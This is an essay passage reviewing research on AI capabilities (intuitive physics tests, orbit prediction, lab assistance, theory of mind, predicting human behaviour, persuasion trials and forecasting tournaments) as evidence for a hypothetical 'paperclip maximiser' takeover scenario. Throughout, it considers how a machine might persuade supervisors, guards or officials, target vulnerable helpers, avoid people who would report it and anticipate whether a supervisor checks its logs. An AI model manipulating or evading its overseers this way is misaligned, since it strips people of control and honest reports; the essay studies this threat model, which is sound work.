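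These scores don't show that the models were less reliable than people. The human volunteers, who had only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, answered 91% of the original questions correctly, so the best models were more accurate. The volunteers weren't asked for 16 correct answers in a row, which someone with a 91% chance of being right each time would manage in about one attempt in five. The selection of questions also favoured the humans, because the researchers had removed questions that people found hard and kept those that a model had answered wrongly.

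People and models made different mistakes on the exam. Across all the questions the researchers first considered, people did best on pictures and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on pictures. A model could therefore do an engineer's calculations correctly but misread a dial.

More thinking time doesn't help much with vision tasks. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its score on the 16-out-of-16 measure rose from 55% to 98% for mathematics and symbols, but only from 67% to 70% for vision.

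Running more copies of a model may not help either. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.9% correctly at least once in four tries. When it got a question wrong, it nearly always got it wrong again, so a second copy checking the first would usually have made the same mistake. Different models often shared errors too. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. This weakens the advantage of numbers and speed, because every copy of an engineer would have the same blind spots.

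The exam is less informative about physics itself, because only 16 of its 544 questions test everyday physical reasoning, such as what gravity does to an object or whether a hidden object still exists. It is more informative about the inspection work that an industry without people would need, such as seeing which of several tangled cables has come loose. Partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed to about a sixth of the failures. The designers of a new factory could avoid much of this difficulty by using barcodes, scales and pressure sensors. That would be harder in an existing mine, where people have always relied on their eyes.

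### Impossible events

Babies look longer at events that surprise them, so psychologists can show a baby a ball that seems to pass through a wall to find out whether the baby expected the wall to stop it. Researchers have adapted this method for AI models that predict video. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that they calculate a "surprise" score for each frame from the model's output. If the model's predictions reflect real physics, a possible event should produce a lower score than an impossible one.

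*IntPhys 2* (2025) is a test of this kind, set in realistic virtual scenes. It covers four principles: objects continue to exist when out of sight, don't change into something else, don't jump from place to place, and don't pass through each other. The scenes include moving shadows, objects that naturally hide one another, and sometimes a moving camera. Most models tested scored about 50%, the same as guessing, while people were almost always right.

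That result is more than a year old, and some models' visual abilities have improved quickly since. In Humanity's First Exam, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right 16 times out of 16 in 74% of the vision families, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in 90%. The surprise score is also an indirect measure. An odd shadow might raise the score as much as a vanishing ball, and the model would then fail even if it had learned that balls don't vanish.

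In the first version of the test, *IntPhys* (2018), 540 people recruited online judged whether short videos showed something impossible. They made more mistakes when the impossible event happened behind a screen, apparently because they couldn't keep track of every object, even though there were never more than a few. A machine might do better than people on those videos just by tracking every object at once.

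A test on which people score almost perfectly, like the newer one, can't reveal superhuman understanding, because a machine that knew far more physics than any person would score the same as an attentive adult. It can still show that a machine lacks something every toddler has, so it works as a minimum requirement for the paperclip scenario. For example, a machine that didn't expect a steel beam to stay where it was when a lorry drove in front of it couldn't safely run a warehouse.

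### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A system can also predict something almost perfectly without having learned the law behind it. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler discovered that each planet moves around the Sun in an ellipse, which was enough to predict where it would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to falling apples and much else:

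F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here F is the gravitational force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether an AI model that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions became extremely accurate, with an average squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than if it had guessed that the planets would stay where they were.

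Next, the researchers examined how the model adapted to new tasks. In Newton's physics, how bodies move depends only on their masses, relative positions and velocities. A model that had learned this should treat two situations as similar when those quantities are similar. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the correct answer was a simple function of those quantities, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. They then compared the copies' answers for new orbits. The copies often gave similar answers for physically very different orbits, and different answers for nearly identical ones.

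In a second, more direct test, the researchers trained the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, then used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In three, the force didn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a much simpler prediction method, the same search found Newton's law every time.

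One objection is that the model could not have worked out a planet's mass from the orbits it saw, because that mass hardly affects the planet's orbit around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly answered this by training another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. That model did no better, and the search again produced a nonsensical formula.

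The failure may still be specific to this kind of network and training. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier project that recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. A follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), began from the observation that nobody knew why the transformer had failed.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025, all trained on a great deal of text about gravity. For each of five solar systems, they gave a model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and the model had to fill in the other forces. Each model's answers were mostly poor. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, or give physicists the same puzzle for comparison. The models are also old now.

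An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such models instead learn only as much as their task requires. Networks trained on records of games chose legal moves almost every time. When the researchers trained one to reproduce the whole board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. This result is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which guarantees an accurate world model only in agents that succeed at many different goals.

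Accurate prediction and transferable understanding therefore need separate tests. WeatherNext may have learned a great deal about how the atmosphere works, or it may have mostly learned patterns without the physics that explains them. We can't tell which from its record on storms like those of the past. Suppose a paperclip maximiser had learned from ten years of records to predict a furnace's temperature to within a degree. Throughout those years, people would have run the furnace, sorted its ore and repaired it. Once they were gone, the machine would need to predict what happens in conditions the records don't cover. An examiner could test this in advance by changing the ore or the repair schedule and asking for new predictions. A few such changes would tell the examiner more than another year of ordinary readings.

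### From written knowledge to laboratory work

By the middle of 2025, leading language models were outperforming experts on written tests of biology, including tests of planning and troubleshooting experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the models would help beginners with practical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet and the best models from three companies, while the other could use the internet but no AI tools. Both had eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks without human guidance. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

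Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks. The difference is far too small to show that either group did better, and the models gave no visible advantage.

AI may still have helped modestly. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and nearly every intermediate step was reached by more of its members. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6. Few people completed the whole sequence, so even if AI had doubled the odds of completing it, the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect.

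Beforehand, a panel of biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to succeed. The panel overestimated both how well the beginners would do and how much AI would help them. Much of the paperclip scenario depends on similar guesses about how quickly knowledge can be turned into working equipment, and this panel's guesses were wrong for a handful of standard tasks.

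Several things may have limited how much the models helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe. In the task that required the most planning, the models often gave wrong details, which a beginner couldn't recognise as wrong. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. People who used the models more didn't do better in the one task where enough people succeeded for the researchers to check.

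The models in the trial were at least a year older than today's, and newer ones may give better advice. The results also depended on both the models' knowledge and beginners' ability to use it, so they can't show how much a machine could do with skilled workers. Early in the scenario, a paperclip maximiser with money could hire experienced technicians who would notice its mistakes. Later it would need robots, which would have to learn the same unwritten skills through practice. But the machine could copy what one robot had learned to every other robot of the same design, whereas each of the 77 people in the AI group had to learn everything from the beginning.

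## Experiments on reading and persuading people

To hire experienced technicians, the factory's machine would have to work out what they believed and wanted, predict how they would respond to an offer, and persuade them to accept it. These are separate abilities. A psychologist may read people well but be too shy to persuade them, and a salesman may succeed by repeating one speech without knowing why it works. Researchers have tested language models on all three abilities, and so far the models have beaten people most clearly at persuasion.

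### Inferring what people believe

Psychologists use false-belief tests to find out whether children can keep track of other people's beliefs. In the best-known version, Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out, and then somebody moves it to a green one. The child has to say where Maxi will look for it. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi doesn't know about the move, but very young children tend to choose the green one.

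*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes two early attempts to give such tests to AI. In a 2024 study, Kosinski tested models on forty new stories, so that they couldn't have memorised the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Ullman had shown in 2023 that such successes could be fragile. In one standard story, somebody finds a bag that is labelled "chocolate" but contains popcorn, and wrongly expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an older model, passed many of the original tests but often failed to notice that changes like this removed the false belief.

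The new question is easier than the old one for anyone who thinks about what the person can see. A model that fails it has probably matched it to a familiar puzzle and given that puzzle's usual answer. A machine that read people this way would do well with supervisors who behaved as textbook examples do, but might miss that a particular supervisor could see the yard from a window.

The best recent models match people on many of these tests, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), but small changes to the format can still cause errors. Models also don't always act on what they infer. A model might correctly state that a supervisor doesn't know about a broken furnace, then write the supervisor an email that assumes they do. Letting a model reason before it answers seems to help, judging by the title of *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026).

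Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, looked inside two medium-sized models to find out how they pass the task. Some components track whether a description differs from the current state of the world, and others then retrieve the answer. The same mechanism also handles cases that don't involve minds, such as a photograph that no longer matches the scene. The models may have other mechanisms that are specific to beliefs. For the paperclip scenario, it matters little how a machine recognises that a supervisor's information is out of date. But recognising this is only a small part of understanding people, and adults find it easy.

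### Predicting the results of experiments

People find behaviour hard enough to predict that a machine could do visibly better. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In a typical survey experiment, researchers show different messages to different groups and compare their answers. Ashokkumar's team asked GPT-4 to answer as various imaginary participants, then compared its average answers between groups.

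GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects in social science experiments and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation remained high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't simply reproducing results from that data. On 15 very large studies that each compared many interventions, the correlation was lower but still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

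The main criticism is that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, as Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology points out. Correlation doesn't reveal this kind of error. If the factory's machine expected one letter to persuade 4% of suppliers and a second letter to persuade 8%, when the true figures were 2% and 4%, it would still choose the better letter but order twice as much wire-bending equipment as it needed. Bickley also warns that a system can predict people's answers without understanding why they give them.

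Combining GPT-4's forecasts with pooled human forecasts gave more accurate predictions than either alone, so neither had reached the limit of what can be predicted. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may already be more accurate than the pooled human forecasts. Accuracy can rise abruptly from one generation of models to the next. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked for predictions about one complex experiment. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for a group of 119 human experts.

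### Centaur and individual choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama, an open language model from Meta, to predict individual choices. They used data from 160 psychological experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and held back a tenth of the participants for testing. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted those participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average score corresponds to assigning a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised models.

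Centaur also worked in some unfamiliar situations. It still predicted choices well when a game's story changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and it did better than the original Llama on logic puzzles, which the researchers had left out of its training.

These results compare Centaur with other models, not with people trying to predict each other. The closest comparison with people comes from four economic games, in which Centaur correctly predicted 64% of human players' choices but only 35% of an artificial player's. People in the original study also predicted human players better than the artificial one. A paperclip maximiser that understood opponents in this way would share people's weakness at predicting artificial players, which would matter if its opponents used AI systems to plan their response.

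*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the main criticism, that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism that produces it, and would probably fit any data with regular patterns. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's answers doesn't show that a system thinks as they do. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they matter less for a machine that only needs correct predictions, at least until it faces conditions unlike those in the data. The data come from psychology experiments in which volunteers have little at stake, so they don't show how officials would behave if somebody tried to seize their country's steelworks.

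Individuals are harder to predict than group averages. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a project in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built an AI imitation of each person. The imitations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If somebody repeated 80% of their own answers, their imitation would get about 68% right. But Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a newer study in which such "digital twins" did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on. An AI planning an escape therefore couldn't rely on a digital twin of its supervisor to predict how the supervisor would react.

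### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest persuasion trials so far. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the model argued for it. On average, the conversations lasted nine minutes and raised agreement by 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. One month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

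Models persuaded best when the researchers told them to provide plenty of facts and evidence. Giving them information about the participant increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. Across all the trials, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to focus on information. Telling another model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

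A smaller trial found a larger effect from personal information. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more after the debate were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without that information, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues are better evidence because they were far larger and tested several methods of personalisation. None of those methods added more than a point, which suggests that personalisation usually helps only a little.

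### Models against human persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested persuasion in a quiz with two options per question, paying 888 people for correct answers. Most had a partner, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The human persuaders earned money whenever they succeeded.

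Quiz-takers gave the answer Claude argued for 68% of the time, compared with 60% for human persuaders. Without a partner, they got 70% of the questions right. Claude raised their accuracy to 82% when it argued for the right answers and lowered it to 55% when it argued for the wrong ones, while human persuaders raised it to 78% and lowered it to 62%. Another model, DeepSeek v3, wasn't clearly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders, though it misled quiz-takers more often than they did.

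The human persuaders in that experiment had no special skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used much stronger opponents, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. Across all four experiments, 6,923 people took part as the targets of persuasion.

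| Persuader | Shift in opinion beyond the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, but this could have been due to chance. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

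The unrestricted models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the models down and shortened their messages, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models only tied with the coached debaters. This suggests that the models beat the debaters by supplying more material, not by understanding the listener better, which is a version of the advantage of numbers and speed within a single conversation. A future model might still write short messages that are more persuasive than any a debater could write.

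Accuracy varied widely in these experiments too. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and persuaders who made more false claims were barely more likely to seem dishonest.

### Whether persuasion levels off

If larger models were no more persuasive than smaller ones, people might be close to the limit of how far anyone can persuade them. The 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues tested models whose training computation varied by a factor of more than 10,000. Each tenfold increase added about 1.6 points of persuasion on average. At that rate, scale alone would add another 10 points only with about two million times as much computation. Among models that companies had refined with their own methods, larger ones weren't reliably more persuasive.

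But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had refined them differently. Slow gains from size may therefore only mean that something else matters more. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed.

A plateau in these trials would also be hard to interpret, because a few minutes of text with a stranger may allow less persuasion than months of contact with a trusted colleague. The comparison with debaters is better evidence about the limits of persuasion. Experts who had prepared, received coaching and could win money still scored several points below the models, so it was possible to exceed the best human performance in this kind of conversation. How much further persuasion could improve beyond the models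 is unknown.

### From a changed answer to lasting control

A paperclip maximiser would need much more than a temporary change of opinion. It would need a supervisor to leave it running, an official to sign a permit or a guard to open a gate, and it might need them to keep cooperating after they discovered what it was doing.

The effects in the 2026 experiments against experts had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A machine could repeat its arguments, but repeated persuasion can become less effective. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude's advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because people became more resistant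 when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz-takers who had confidently rejected one of its false arguments followed its later advice only 60% of the time, about as often as they followed a person's.

Getting people to act is also different from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. After a conversation of about seven minutes, people were 13 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in the first experiment and 20 points in the second. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. The results are therefore evidence that a machine could mobilise sympathisers, but much weaker evidence that it could recruit its opponents.

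Outside a paid survey, a persuader must also get people to discuss the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when it could bring the subject up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. The open conversation shifted support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while the eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted it by about one point, a change that could have been chance.

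The hidden persuasion had few opportunities to work. Forty per cent of the people in that group never discussed basic income with the chatbot, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to its home page. A machine in charge of a factory would have more opportunities, because its supervisors would have to talk to it about the decisions it was trying to influence. But they would also have a reason to check its reports, since they could lose their jobs over a false one about a furnace.

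None of these experiments tested a persuader on people who knew it meant them harm. Most of the evidence also comes from political issues and Western countries, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out. But averages can understate the danger, because a machine that could contact millions of people might need only a few helpers. It could concentrate on people who were lonely, short of money or already sympathetic. It would also have to avoid people who would report it, and we can learn little about the size of either group from a shift in average opinion.

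### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The contest with debaters and canvassers doesn't directly refute this, because changing one's mind about a policy needn't be against one's interests. The same is true of donating to charity, which the last of those experiments tested. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did, while professional fundraisers increased donations by only about 7 pence.

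The results do weaken one of the reasons behind the prediction, which was that speed isn't an advantage in most work, as it is in chess. In written persuasion, speed helped the models enough to beat some of the best debaters in the world. Whether that counts as "meaningfully" outperforming them depends on whether the humans may use AI too. In these experiments, the researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent that.

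The quiz by Liu and colleagues comes closest to testing the prediction, because people who followed bad advice lost money. Claude reduced the number of correct answers about twice as much as human persuaders did. But the human persuaders weren't trained, the sums were small, and the participants didn't know they were acting against their interests. Fraud victims don't know this either, so the quiz is a fair small-scale model of fraud, but a poor model of persuading a guard to open a gate that the guard knows should stay shut.

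## Forecasting tournaments as a test of understanding events

If a guard did open the gate, the guard's employer might call the police, a newspaper might take an interest, and the government might order an inspection. A machine planning a takeover would have to judge how likely each of these responses was. Forecasting tournaments test this kind of judgement. The organisers ask people and machines for the probabilities of future events, then score the answers once the outcomes are known. In mid-2025 the best human forecasters were still clearly ahead, but by late 2026 the best machines had roughly caught up.

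### Why unresolved questions make a clean test

Language models are trained on much of what people have written, so a correct answer about a 2022 election may show only that the result was in the training data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that questions about future events carry no such risk. Examiners also don't have to know more than the model, as they did when marking physics problems, because they can check its forecasts against what happens.

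Researchers sometimes save time by using old questions and hiding everything written after a certain date. Later information can still leak through, for example if the model's web search finds an article that somebody updated after that date. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses several papers that used old questions to claim that language models had beaten top forecasters. It considers the claim unproven, partly because many of the papers report leaks, and recommends live tournaments instead.

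### Scoring a probability

Most tournaments of this kind use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that wire will cost more in March than in February. The score for that question is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25.

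The rule rewards honest forecasts. If the chance of an event is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. One who exaggerates and says 100% can expect to score 0 four times out of five and 1 otherwise, for a worse average of 0.20.

In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters scored 0.085 and the best AI systems 0.102. If forecasters are equally confident about every question and well calibrated, so that things they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time, their average score is p(1 − p), where p is their confidence. A score of 0.102 then corresponds to a confidence of about 88%, and 0.085 to about 91%. In 100 questions, the AI system's favoured outcome would fail to happen about 12 times and the superforecasters' about 9 times. This only gives an idea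 of the size of the gap, because real forecasters are surer about some questions than others and the published scores include an adjustment for difficulty.

### ForecastBench

Those scores come from ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's president is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who coined "superforecaster". Half of the test's questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from public records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions" from platforms where people bet on events or estimate their chances. Market questions more often require judgement about something that has never happened before, while looking up a lot of figures helps with dataset questions.

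By July 2026 the gap had almost closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Over both kinds of question, systems from three companies were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. The first figure means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 41% of the time. The systems could no longer be far behind, though these results don't prove that they were equally accurate.

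AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for those questions alone. On market questions, Cassi's system and one anonymous submission ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, and Cassi's was the first named AI system to do so. The Institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, because the margins of error overlap a great deal.

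Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives later figures on an index where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and general language models without special tuning just over 61. Whether machines have become superhuman at this task therefore depends on the choice of human baseline, since the best AI system easily beats the public but only ties with superforecasters.

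### FutureEval

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more up-to-date comparison in a tournament series called FutureEval. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, answer some of the same questions as AI forecasting programs, or "bots". According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, both groups answered the same 99 questions in early 2026. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions and combined their forecasts into a team forecast.

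For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually happened. If a strike takes place after the professionals gave it an 80% chance and the bots 72%, the bots score −10.5. A score of 0 means that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Probability the bots typically gave to the actual outcome, as a share of the professionals' | Clear lead for the professionals? |
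|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 82% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% | No |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a p-value of 0.935. The score is near zero, but there were so few questions that the p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points in either direction, so either side could still have a modest lead. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

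Larger teams of bots did worse. All 274 summer bots together scored −12.08, far below the best ten. In spring, the top two bots together did better than the top one alone, but adding more brought no gain, and scores began to decline at about ten bots. The full set included many weak bots, so this isn't a test of 274 copies of the best one, but it does show that having many forecasters isn't an advantage in itself.

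In a separate competition, the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete directly. On 20 August 2026, a bot was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, warns that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. A year earlier, De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

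De Neufville now thinks judgement matters less than he used to believe, because people often use it to avoid analysis that would take too long. An AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. A person with enough time and a translator could have done both. If this is how machines caught up, they did so mainly through numbers and speed.

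### An old baseline

ForecastBench's human scores come from 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts once, in July 2024. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the Institute has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it compares each forecaster's Brier score with that of the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that the superforecasters scored 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions, 0.017 better than the market's 0.100. An AI system matches them if it beats the market by the same margin on its own questions. The Institute concedes that the overall comparison becomes less reliable with time.

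In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment argues that the comparison is also unfair to people. It sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objection is reasonable. The people in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, while superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives. Good Judgment cites research in which teams consistently outperformed individuals.

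FutureEval partly answers this objection, because it uses current professionals who can talk to each other. Good Judgment pointed out in July that Metaculus's professionals had always beaten the machines by a large margin. In September, Metaculus published spring results showing that most of that margin had disappeared.

By contrast, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objects that ForecastBench compares a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The median is usually more accurate than any particular member. By that argument, a machine that ties with the crowd is probably better than most of the people in it. But Cassi's system combines forecasts from several models, so it is also a kind of crowd.

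The Institute promised a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, and Harford reported in October that it was still gathering human forecasts. Good Judgment fears that forecasts from another single round would also go out of date, and would prefer a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts.

### Copied prices

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question, so a system could score well by repeating that price. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment complains that nobody has established whether the leading systems do any better than copying the price.

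Dominus tested the idea on 423,396 forecasts from resolved market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price forecasters were shown, but the calculation uses the price ten days later, when the forecasts were due. That later price was more accurate, so the test is somewhat harsh. Still, three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than the estimated score of the earlier price.

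In the Institute's own runs, standard models typically scored 51.5 on Harford's index when they answered market questions without seeing the market price, which is little better than always saying 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 71 by submitting the price unchanged. Standard models' results on these questions are therefore weak evidence that they understand events.

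Copying the market price can't explain the best results as easily. Cassi's system scored almost six points more than repeating the price would have, and the superforecasters scored almost five more. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right. AI systems also do well on dataset questions, which have no betting price to copy.

A paperclip maximiser could forecast elections or interest rates from market prices, which reflect what other people know. It would have to work out for itself whether a particular supervisor was about to read a log file, because there would be no market on that. An examiner could test the same ability by asking about obscure local events that nobody was betting on.

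### Short questions and trading profits

The spring FutureEval questions all resolved between January and May 2026. They included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and what petrol would cost in April. Good Judgment notes that such short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude. The argument for them is that only short-term questions can be scored quickly, and that a planner who moves step by step needs many short-term forecasts. But someone deciding where to build a steelworks also needs to know what the region will be like in ten years.

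Some people find trading profits more convincing than leaderboards. Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that one founder's AI system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting exchange Kalshi. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%.

This is weaker evidence than a tournament, even if both reports are true. People whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about them, so we hear mostly from the winners, some of whom were lucky. A trader also doesn't have to beat the best forecasters, only the people on the other side of each bet. Alexander points out that skilled humans can beat betting markets too, but need hours to find and analyse a mispriced bet, while a machine can check hundreds of markets every week. The Kalshi founder said that the system couldn't repeat its success because it had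 already taken most of the easy money. A machine could therefore make profits like these through speed, without forecasting better than a good human forecaster.

### How much headroom is left

A tie between the best people and the best machines doesn't show whether either has reached the predictability ceiling. Suppose every event in a tournament has a 90% chance of happening, given everything anyone could find out. The best possible Brier score is then 0.09, and superforecasters who achieve it cannot improve. If better research could have made forecasters certain about half of the events, the best possible score would be 0.045.

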